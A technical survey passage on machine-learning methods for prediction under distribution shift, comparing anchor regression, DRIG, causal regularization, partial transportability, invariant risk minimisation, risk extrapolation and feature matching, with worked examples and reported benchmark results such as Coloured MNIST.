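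The monitor example shows how much this can increase the error. Suppose the ball is centred on a single hospital whose monitors have no offset, and distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice. A ball of radius 4 is just large enough to include a squared offset of 8. It also includes a population whose readings have the same distribution as before but whose true values are two units higher at every reading, and another whose true values are two units lower. No predictor can fit both populations, so every predictor has an error of at least 4.5 somewhere in the ball. Anchor regression can guarantee an error of at most 0.90 because it protects only against shifts in the monitors, and this guarantee does not apply if the patients change.

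Some familiar methods protect against a similarly simple set of shifts. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, usually to prevent overfitting. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that it also has the lowest worst-case prediction error of any linear model when the new domain can add independent measurement error, up to a fixed variance, to every feature.

### Shifts in spread as well as in averages

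Suppose now that the monitors at both hospitals are right on average, but those at the second have extra random error of variance 2. Anchor regression again reduces to least squares, with a coefficient of one third, because the average residual is zero at both hospitals. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, close this gap with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It compares whole errors instead of average residuals:

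$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

Here $R_e$ is the mean squared error in domain $e$, the weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1, and domain 0 is a reference domain with the least disturbance. In the example, $R_0 = (1-b)^2 + b^2$, and the second hospital's error is $2b^2$ higher. With equal weights, the objective is $(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$, the same as before, so $\gamma = 8$ again gives a coefficient of 0.1. The guarantee now covers any extra monitor error with a mean square of up to 8, whether constant or random.

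DRIG requires a linear model with the same coefficients in every domain, and a reference domain whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction. Under these assumptions, Shen and colleagues prove that its objective equals the worst-case error over all noise with second moments up to $S_0 + \gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e - S_0)$, where $S_e$ is the matrix of second moments of the noise in domain $e$. If the domains differ only in their averages, DRIG is identical to anchor regression. The guarantee does not cover a changed coefficient. When $b$ goes from 1 to −1, the covariance between $Y$ and its effect changes but their variances do not, so neither domain can serve as the reference.

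Shen and colleagues tested the method on human retinal cells in which other researchers had disrupted one gene at a time. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten smaller sets, each with one of the ten genes disrupted. In the test sets, the disrupted gene was one the model never observed. The worst error across 50 test sets fell as $\gamma$ rose, and levelled off above about 5. Anchor regression also improved with larger $\gamma$, but its worst error was generally higher. However, Shen and colleagues chose these 50 sets from several hundred because least squares fitted to undisturbed cells did worst on them, so the test gives little evidence of how much accuracy the protection sacrifices on milder shifts.

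They also predicted the heart rates of intensive care patients two to three days after admission, training on 784 patients from four American regions and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression and group-wise robust optimisation, which minimises the error in the worst training group. Neither of those two methods improved on ordinary least squares. None of the four regions met the condition for a reference domain, so the result is encouraging for using DRIG when the theory's assumptions don't hold, though the test set was small.

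If developers have some data from the new domain, they can use it to set $\gamma$ and the weights. In the gene task, two versions of DRIG that did this with a fairly small number of labelled cells outperformed every method that used only the training data.

### Two domains and no causal model

A reference domain is hard to find if every domain has been disturbed in its own way. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need one. It requires two training domains with finite variances, but their data need not come from a linear model or from the same causal graph. The predictor is linear, though its inputs can include nonlinear functions of the original features.

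The method first finds the coefficients $\beta^*$ at which the difference between the two domains' errors is stationary, meaning that a small change in the coefficients changes both errors by the same amount. It then minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\beta-\beta^*)^\top G^+(\beta-\beta^*).$$

The matrix $G^+$ is the difference between the two domains' second-moment matrices for the features, with any negative eigenvalues made positive. The penalty is therefore heaviest in the directions where the domains differ most. The objective equals the worst-case error over a set of distributions whose second moments stay below a limit computed from the two domains. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is least squares with equal weight on each domain.

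The guarantee needs so few assumptions because it covers every distribution that satisfies the limit, whether or not a real process could generate it. The two domains with $b = 1$ and $b = -1$ show the difference this makes. The opposite values of $b$ cancel, so least squares returns the causal predictor, with a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect. But $\beta^*$ has a weight of 2 on the cause. As $\gamma$ grows, the weight moves from 1 towards 2 and the error in both domains rises from 1 towards 2, which is no better than a constant prediction. Berarducci and colleagues prove that $\beta^*$ is causal under extra conditions. One is that the average product of each feature and the causal predictor's residual is the same in both domains, which is not true when $b$ changes.

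The paper chooses $\gamma$ by cross-validation, keeping the value with the smallest penalty term on held-out training data. This criterion favors estimates close to $\beta^*$ rather than accurate predictions in a new domain, so with plenty of data it would select a larger $\gamma$ in this example too.

Their main test used the same retinal cells as the DRIG study, but with all 417 test sets that remained after training. With 11,485 undisturbed and 1,120 disturbed training cells, least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of the test sets. Most differences were small, but some of the new method's gains were larger. With only 100 cells from each training domain, least squares had the lower error in 22.8% of the test sets. Berarducci and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the noisier estimates that least squares produces from small samples. An ordinary ridge penalty also reduces this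 noise, so the small-sample result is weak evidence that the new method protects against shift itself. By the researchers' approximate classification, 198 of the 417 test sets lay within the guaranteed set for the full training data, so more than half had no guarantee.

The two studies of retinal cells are compatible. Protection helped on the shifts that hurt least squares most, but slightly worsened performance on many of the others.

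A second experiment tested whether the method identifies causes, using data from the light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp and sensors. Of 17 candidate features, five directly affected the target sensor. Across the 857 pairs of domains for which cross-validation chose a positive $\gamma$, the method found 3.19 of the five on average, compared with 3.23 for least squares, and correctly left out 68% of the other features, compared with 64%. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) presents an older method with a similar name but a different purpose. It uses ridge and lasso penalties to reduce the distortion that hidden common causes introduce within a single dataset.

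### Synthetic environments from one dataset

Many datasets don't record domains or anchors. For these, Yang and colleagues replace observed differences between domains with the assumption that $Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The causal function then has the same mean squared error at every predicted value, since its error is always $\varepsilon$. If a candidate function is more accurate when its predictions are low than when they are high, it cannot be $g_0$.

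The method turns this into a penalty in three steps:

1. Compute the candidate's predictions on the training data.
2. For each threshold $s$, compare the error among cases with predictions up to $s$ with the error over all cases. Each such subset acts as a synthetic environment.
3. Square the discrepancies, after scaling each by the share of cases in its subset, and average them over the thresholds.

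Training minimises the ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. A finite $\lambda$ protects against covariate shifts that change how often different predicted values occur. These shifts form a narrower class than those in anchor regression and DRIG, which can also alter how $Y$ arises.

Functions other than $g_0$ can pass the check, so Yang and colleagues need a further condition to prove that the method approaches $g_0$ as $\lambda$ grows. If the data are jointly normal, the least-squares residual is independent of the prediction, so the penalty is zero and the method returns least squares however large $\lambda$ is. In the example with one cause and one effect, it would therefore still use the unstable effect as a predictor. The noise assumption can also fail. If costs vary more among sicker patients, the true causal function makes larger errors where its prediction is higher,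 and the penalty pushes the method away from that function.

In simulations that satisfied the assumption, the method recovered the causal function and stayed accurate under interventions on effects of $Y$. On the retinal cell data, combining the penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. This result supports using the penalty in addition to observed domains more than using it in place of them.

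### Bounds from a causal graph

The methods so far infer the possible shifts from data or from a distance measure. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, instead ask developers to state them by supplying a causal graph, including any hidden common causes, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between each training domain and the new one. If the graph and the training data together determine a classifier's error in the new domain, the error is transportable. Otherwise, partial transportability gives the tightest upper bound on it.

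The calculation is simplest with binary variables. If $X$ affects $Y$ and both are 0 or 1, $Y$ can respond in only four ways: always 0, always 1, equal to $X$, or opposite to $X$. Any causal model of the pair, even one with a hidden common cause, reduces to eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of $X$ and a response of $Y$. The probabilities must reproduce the training data, and mechanisms that two domains share must have the same probabilities in both. A computer then searches the permitted values for the classifier's largest possible error, which is the bound. In one example, a classifier had errors of roughly 10% and 6% in two training domains, and the bound for the new domain was about 18%. For images and other large problems, neural networks replace the probabilities, and the bound is then exact only with unlimited data and successful optimisation.

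The bound can justify predicting the target $Y$ from one of its effects. In a simulation with binary variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues compared three classifiers. The first used the causes of $Y$ and an unstable feature that revealed most of the noise in $Y$. The second used only the causes, and the third used only an effect of $Y$ whose mechanism could not change.

| Features used | Error in the two training domains | Error in one new domain |
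|---|---|---|
| Causes and unstable feature | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Stable effect only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

Across all new domains that the graph allowed, the first classifier's error could reach 90%, while the other two classifiers' errors stayed close to their training levels. A stable effect of this kind is safe to use only if the developers are right that its mechanism cannot change, and Butler and colleagues warn that causal graphs are often wrong.

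The same calculation can train a classifier. The algorithm finds the permitted domain in which the current classifier does worst, generates data from it, retrains the classifier to do well on all the domains generated so far, and repeats. Jalaldoust and colleagues tried this on the task of telling digits of five or more from smaller ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, and the graph allowed that link to change. An early classifier relied on colour, so the algorithm generated a domain with the colours reversed. After training on both kinds of data, the classifier used the shape of the digit instead.

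The method estimated its own final worst-case error at about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. Ordinary training had a worst-case error of 95%, group-wise robust optimisation 90%, and invariant risk minimisation 65%, all worse than guessing at random. These three methods were not given the graph, so most of the difference comes from knowing in advance that colour was the unstable feature.

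## Learning invariant features with neural networks

Most of the methods so far start from features already recorded as separate columns, such as smoking, dose or heart rate. In a photograph, the columns are pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue for a different approach in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that causation happens between the objects photographed, not between pixels, so a causal graph of pixels makes little sense. The pixel that shows a cow's ear in one picture may show grass in the next. Text has a similar problem because "good" means something else after "not", so no fixed list of words contains the causes of a reader's verdict.

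Selecting features can fail even with two columns. In the earlier example, $Y := X_1 + U$ and $X_2 := bY + V$, with $b=1$ in one domain and $b=-1$ in another. Suppose the instruments record only the sum $X_1 + X_2$ and the difference $X_1 - X_2$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from the sum is 0.5 in the first domain and −0.5 in the second, while the best slope for the difference is −0.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If a regression uses both, the best weights on the sum and difference are 0.5 and 0 in the first domain, and 0 and 0.5 in the second. No non-empty subset of the columns has a stable relation to $Y$, so invariant causal prediction selects neither column. The average of the two columns is $X_1$, which does have a stable relation to $Y$, but a method has to construct this feature from the columns.

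### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ might be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. IRM looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training domain:

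$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

Here $R_e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, grass was a stronger sign of a cow in one set of pictures than in the other. No single $w$ is therefore optimal in both sets if $\Phi$ keeps the background, but one classifier can serve both if $\Phi$ keeps only the animal's shape. To tell these cases apart, the method needs to know which domain each example came from. Developers often lose this information by shuffling their data, as with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose creators mixed the writers to make the training and test sets alike.

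For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the constraint means that the average label among inputs with the same features, $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$, is the same in every domain where those features occur. Patel notes that this condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, which compares the whole distribution of $Y$. The weaker condition is useful when some domains are noisier than others. Extra noise in $Y$ leaves the average label unchanged but changes the distribution of the errors, so invariant causal prediction rejects even the true causes.

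### A penalty that a network can minimise

Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain for each candidate representation. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

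The gradient measures how the loss in domain $e$ would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. If rescaling would reduce the loss in some domain, 1 is not the optimal classifier there, and the penalty is positive. With $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary training.

For squared error, the gradient for a predictor $f$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(f-Y)]$, so the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$. The least squares predictor fitted at $b=1$, $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$, has zero gradient in that domain. At $b=-1$, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is 0.5 and $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ is −0.5, so the gradient is 2 and the penalty is 4. The causal predictor $X_1$ has zero gradient in both domains.

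Arjovsky and colleagues rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier, because it jumps at the point where the representation completely removes an unstable feature. As the representation shrinks that feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty does not fall smoothly. Fixing $w$ also prevents the network from making the penalty vanish by shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match, which would leave its predictions unchanged.

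### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use a simpler signal, the error itself. A predictor that relies on an unstable feature will usually be more accurate in some training domains than in others. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises this difference. The version they found most effective, V-REx, minimises

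$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\Phi),\dots,R_m(\Phi)\big).$$

The name comes from a second version, MM-REx, which minimises the worst error over shifts larger than those between the training domains. If a model's error is 10% in one domain and 20% in another, a shift twice as large in the same direction would give $2\times20\%-10\%=30\%$. Robust optimisation over the training groups covers only mixtures of the two domains, where the error never exceeds 20%. Extrapolation gives some domains negative weight, and the resulting "distribution" can contain negative probabilities, so some of the shifts it guards against could never occur. Extrapolation can also cause training to raise the error in the easiest domain to close the gap.

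IRM and REx have different weaknesses. If only $P(X)$ changes between domains, the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM offers no advantage over ordinary training. REx can still help, for example by making a small network devote more of its capacity to a domain it handles badly. But if one domain is noisier, REx treats the extra error as it would a poor fit, and may make the predictions worse elsewhere to equalise the errors. Krueger and colleagues found that REx did poorly on simulated tasks of this kind, where IRM succeeded.

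### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the task of classifying red and green MNIST digits that Jalaldoust and colleagues later used for their causal bounds. Colour again agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues also added noise by flipping 25% of the labels at random before colouring the digits.

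The digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain, which is the most a predictor that ignores colour can achieve. A predictor that uses only colour would score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test domain. The table combines the original scores with those of Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
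| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Robust optimisation over training groups | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ceiling without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM and V-REx came within about six points of a network that could not see colour. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain, which developers would not have in practice. Held-out data from the training domains cannot replace it, because colour is useful there too and a model that uses it scores best. In DomainBed, a benchmark suite for domain generalisation, selecting models with such held-out data gave scores of 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx on its version of the task.

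The results were also sensitive to covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues tested variants in which the two training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. V-REx did better than IRM in each variant, but neither was reliable. In a random search over 340 settings with a strong imbalance, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

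The flipped labels matter because, without them, shape would predict every label correctly and colour would not. A network with enough data could then reach zero error in every domain by using shape. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that ordinary training is sensible in such cases, and they expect many image tasks to be close to this because people label the pictures by looking at them. Even so, zero training error does not prove that a network has learned the shape. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that classifies most cows and camels by the background and memorises the few exceptions, then gets every new cow on a beach wrong.

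### Too few domains

Two training domains may not be enough for IRM even in a linear problem with two features, although they were enough for Coloured MNIST. In the running example, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ recorded separately, let $b$ be 1 in one training domain and 0.5 in the other. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $2b/(2b^2+1)$, which is 0.67 in both domains. The predictor that uses only the unstable feature $X_2$ therefore satisfies IRM's constraint by coincidence. Its errors in the two domains, 0.67 and 1.33, average 1, the same as for the causal predictor, so the two predictors score equally on the IRM objective. At $b=-1$, the causal predictor still has an error of 1, but the predictor based on $X_2$ has an error of 6.

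Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_2$ because the size of the error differs between the domains. REx would also detect that difference, but it has a different false solution. The predictor $X_1+0.67X_2$ has an error of exactly 1 in both training domains, again tying with the causal predictor, but its error is 3.67 at $b=-1$. A third domain with another value of $b$ rules out both false solutions.

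This fits the conditions in the two papers. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear representation of rank $r$, built from $d$ inputs, stays invariant in new domains if there are at least $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different training domains. With two inputs and a single output feature, that means three domains. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors identify the causal predictor in a linear model if the domains include three distinct interventions on every feature, all the causes are observed and the noise is constant. Their proof requires three interventions because setting the errors equal gives a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions.

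Such counts become impractical for images. Under the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues, reducing 10,000 pixels to 100 features would require 10,000 domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives a sharper threshold that depends only on the number of unstable features, $d_e$. In the paper's model, the label is 1 or −1. Stable and unstable features are normally distributed around means that change sign with the label, and the unstable means also differ between domains. The observed input is an invertible function of all the features, and the method is trained on unlimited data.

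If that function is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training domains, then under mild conditions any non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only stable features. If there are $d_e$ domains or fewer and the unstable means are linearly independent, the best solution always uses unstable features. This is because a weighted sum of $d_e$ features has $d_e$ weights, and each domain adds one equation, which requires the sum to have the same relation to the label as in the other domains. If there are at least as many weights as equations, some choice of weights satisfies all the equations.

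For example, suppose every feature has variance 1 and the two classes are equally common. The one stable feature has a mean of 1 for the positive class. Two unstable features have means of 2 and 1 in the first training domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so it looks stable. A classifier that uses this sum and the stable feature satisfies the constraint and has 99% accuracy in both domains, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone. In a new domain where the unstable means are −2 and −1, the classifier's accuracy falls to 7%.

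Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy the constraint using unstable features alone and still beat the best stable predictor in training, if the unstable features are informative enough. This is true of the sum in the example, which by itself gives 98% accuracy in training.

### Far from the training domains

If the input is a nonlinear function of the features, more domains may not help unless they cover the range of possible shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features inside a set of balls, and all the features outside them, as ordinary training would. The balls are centered on the means of each training domain's unstable features, one for each label, and are large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's data.

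Almost no training example lies outside the balls, so IRMv1's penalty is close to zero. With 1,000 unstable features and balls 22% wider than the typical distance of a data point from its mean, the bound puts fewer than one training example in 30 trillion outside, too few for any realistic dataset to reveal the difference. If a new domain's unstable means are far enough away, almost all of its examples lie outside the balls, and the predictor does no better than ERM. If the unstable features' relation to the label has reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets more than 97% of cases wrong. The same construction works against REx and several other objectives.

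The theorem proves that such a solution exists and that the objective allows it, but not that gradient descent finds it. The IRM networks trained on Coloured MNIST did generalise to a reversed correlation. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The result is still serious for IRM, because the method was supposed to improve on ERM in distant domains.

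### What the practical version misses

Kamath and colleagues found a further problem, which persists with unlimited data and many domains. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and changed how often each agrees with the label. Shape agrees in 90% of cases, while colour agrees in 80% and 75% in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. Labels are 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the prediction when shape indicates a label of 1. The IRMv1 row gives the limit as the penalty becomes very large.

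| Predictor | Colour also points to 1 | Colour points to −1 | Loss in training | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full two-level problem finds the predictor that ignores colour, but IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, although its penalty is zero. This happens because IRMv1 replaces an arbitrary classifier with a single number. Full IRM requires the average label to match for each value of the prediction, while IRMv1 requires only that rescaling all the predictions together would not help, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. In the first training domain, the average label is 0.95 when shape and colour both point to 1, and 0.38 when colour disagrees. IRMv1's predictions are slightly too high in the first case and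 too low in the second, and these errors cancel in the gradient.

The cancellation happens at every strength of the colour correlation, so adding training domains does not reveal it. IRMv1 chooses the same predictor as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each added domain. This harms the predictor's confidence but not its accuracy, because all three predictors still predict the class indicated by the shape and classify 90% of test cases correctly.

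Real networks showed a milder version of the problem. With the new numbers and actual digit images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss over 100 runs with random settings. With the original numbers, IRMv1 was clearly better, but choosing the run with the lowest training objective would have given a model with a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

A very strong penalty also causes problems with finite data, because even a stable relation differs slightly between samples from different domains. When Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates in three training domains by at most half a percentage point, the strict version of IRMv1 returned zero for every input. A weaker penalty avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

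*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a fix that compares domains directly, by requiring the average product of prediction and label, $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$, to be the same in each. In a linear model this condition is linear in the weights, which removes the false solutions of IRMv1, though the guarantee again needs more domains than unstable features. The fix assumes that the stable features and the label have the same distribution in every domain. If an intervention raises the variance of $X_1$ in the running example from 1 to 4, $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ also rises from 1 to 4, and the condition rules out the causal predictor.

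Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, now describes the evidence that it improves on ERM as "limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and to how little can be inferred from a single label about the mechanism that produced it. He still defends the underlying principle and has turned to language models, where he suggests testing, when a model is used, whether a statement holds across changes of context. If a training corpus repeated many times that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained on it would assign the claim a high probability, but independent sources would still contradict it.

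### When a spurious correlation can be removed at all

These failures leave open whether a better algorithm could succeed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question in a model with normally distributed data. An input with $d$ dimensions contains $k$ stable directions, which determine the label up to noise, and $d-k$ unstable ones. In the case the paper analyses most fully, each unstable feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple varies between domains, as $b$ does in the running example.

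Their main quantity is the diversity of the domains, $\gamma$. It measures how much the expected value of an unstable feature, given the stable ones, differs between domains, for whichever unstable feature differs most. In the running example with $X_1$ of variance 1, $\gamma$ is the difference between the two values of $b$. If $b$ is the same in every domain, $\gamma$ is zero and no amount of data can separate the stable directions from the others.

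The stable directions can be identified, barring exact cancellations, if the differences between domains span all $d-k$ unstable directions. This takes at least $d-k+1$ domains, the same threshold as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With one unstable feature, two domains are therefore enough, whereas IRM needed three above, because Zhou and colleagues compare the whole distribution of the label, not just its average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer domains may be enough if the unstable features vary in a simple, structured way.

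With a finite sample there is also a threshold for the number of examples. If $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of domains, the critical number per domain is

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half that number, every method's worst-case error stays above a fixed level. With more than twice that number, some method has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal E|\gamma^2)$. Halving the diversity $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data needed. Domains with $b=1$ and $b=-1$ would need a sixteenth as many examples as domains with $b=1$ and $b=0.5$, if the constant in the formula were the same for both. The result also requires diversity in every unstable direction, so it does not apply with fewer than $d-k+1$ domains.

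Even with enough data, finding invariant features may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with a single stable direction and as few as two domains in which an exhaustive search needs only a moderate number of examples. But any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve the problem of finding a hidden combination of a few features that predicts a label, which they assume is hard. They do not derive this hardness from a more standard assumption, so the barrier depends on their assumption being true. The barrier also concerns the worst case. They note that the task is easier, for example, when the stable features depend on only a few inputs, or when the correlation between the unstable features and the label visibly changes between domains.

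In their simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, the method found 20% of the stable features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and all of them when it was 0.6. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share found from 70% to 100%. These tests used four domains by default, far fewer than the 17 that the full condition would require, so finding the stable features depended on the simpler structure of the data. On hard simulated cases, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

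Finite samples also make stability hard to test, even for features already in a table. Patel ran simulations of two natural designs for a general test of invariance. Both were meant to reject truly stable relations 5% of the time, but they rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

For images, Zhou and colleagues trained networks on an easier version of Coloured MNIST, in which a greyscale model reached 93%. With 500 training examples, accuracy under shift was 82% for the greyscale model, 72% for IRM and 69% for ERM. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and ERM 90%. Both methods came much closer to the greyscale model with more data, and IRM was only slightly more accurate than ERM in both cases.

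Their test on photographs of faces is less informative about diversity. The task was to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with sex in the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 82% to 90% for IRM and from 76% to 89% for ERM between the settings labelled low and high diversity. But the high-diversity setting reduced the bias shared by the training domains from 0.9 to zero, so the improvement may come from less biased data rather than more varied domains.

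## Domain generalisation without a known causal graph

IRM and REx look for a predictor whose relation to the target is the same in every training domain. Other methods keep something else constant across domains, and some need more information than each example's domain. None requires a full causal graph, but the graph behind the data still affects which of them will help.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What developers must supply |
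|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | The distribution of the features, overall or within each class | The domain of each example |
| Group DRO | The data within each group, while group sizes change | The group of each example |
| Last-layer retraining | The features that a network has already learned | A small dataset with equal numbers from each group |
| Invariant pairs | The prediction when an irrelevant detail changes | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that detail |
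| Random intercepts | The relation between input and target, apart from an offset for each domain | The domain of each example |
| Pretraining | The features learned from broad data | A large, varied dataset or a model trained on one |

### Matching features across domains

If a network's features have the same distribution at every hospital, a classifier built on them cannot tell the hospitals apart. Feature matching turns this idea into a penalty:

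$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{e<e'} D\big(P_e(\Phi(X)),\,P_{e'}(\Phi(X))\big).$$

As before, $\Phi$ turns the input into features, $w$ is the classifier and $R_e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$. $D$ is a distance between two distributions.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) lists the main choices of $D$. Methods that use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) match average features across domains, and CORAL matches feature covariances. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) replaces the distance with a second network trained to predict each example's domain from its features, while $\Phi$ is trained to make those predictions fail. None of these penalties uses the label, so developers can also apply them to any unlabelled data they have from the new domain.

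Ignoring the label when matching features causes errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients at hospital A have a disease but only 10 of 100 at hospital B, and that a network can detect the disease perfectly. Its output is positive for 50 patients at A and 10 at B, so the penalty is above zero. If the features match exactly, the classifier must flag the same number of patients, $f$, at both hospitals. It then makes at least $|50-f|$ mistakes at A and $|f-10|$ at B. These add up to at least 40 for any $f$, so matching raises the error rate across the 200 patients from zero to at least 20%.

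One way to reach that minimum is to flag the 50 sick patients at A, and the 10 sick patients and 40 healthy ones at B. To flag healthy patients at B but not at A, the network needs some sign of the hospital, such as a scanner artefact, and matching was supposed to remove such signs.

Matching the features within each class avoids this problem. A perfect detector is positive for every sick patient and negative for every healthy one at both hospitals, so it incurs no penalty. MMD and DANN both have versions that match within classes, but these need labels from every domain they match.

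### Which penalty suits which graph

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) shows that matching within classes is not always right either, because the right choice depends on how the data arise. In the paper's model, nuisance factors such as the lighting of a photograph affect the input but not the label. A hidden common cause links those factors to the label, and only its distribution changes between domains. For example, staff might leave the room lights on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and more so at some clinics than at others.

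Wang and Veitch prove that only three kinds of causal graph fit this description. Each kind implies a different condition on the part of the input that the nuisance factors do not affect. Below, $E$ is the domain and $\perp$ means "is independent of".

| Task | How the data arise | Condition on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Detect eye disease from a photograph of the retina | The disease affects the photograph | Same distribution within each class: $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$ |
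| Predict whether readers will find a review helpful | The text affects the verdict, and so does the readers' mood | Same distribution overall: $\Phi(X)\perp E$ |
| Predict a disease from many medical tests | The tests reflect both causes and effects of the disease | Same relation to the label: $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$ |

The retina example comes from a real deployment, in which a screening model performed differently across 11 clinics in Thailand. Possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Because the disease affects the photograph, a change in prevalence alters the overall distribution of the features but not their distribution within each class. In the example of medical tests, the stable features are the causes of the disease, so the appropriate condition is the one used in invariant causal prediction and IRM. Imposing the wrong condition can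 make a model depend more on the nuisance factors, as matching did at the two hospitals.

Even the right condition does not always make predictions reliable. It does for the medical tests, where one predictor is best in every domain. For the retina, a classifier's error can change only because the classes become more or less common. If it misses 20% of sick patients and flags 5% of healthy ones, its overall error rises from 6.5% to 9.5% when prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. The reviews have no general guarantee of reliability, because more cheerful readers may judge the same text differently.

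The distinction also matters for IRM. Coloured MNIST has the same kind of graph as the retina example, because the label determines the colour. IRM failed when Wang and Veitch varied the label frequencies between domains in a simplified version of that task. They add that IRM users routinely equalise these frequencies, often without documenting it.

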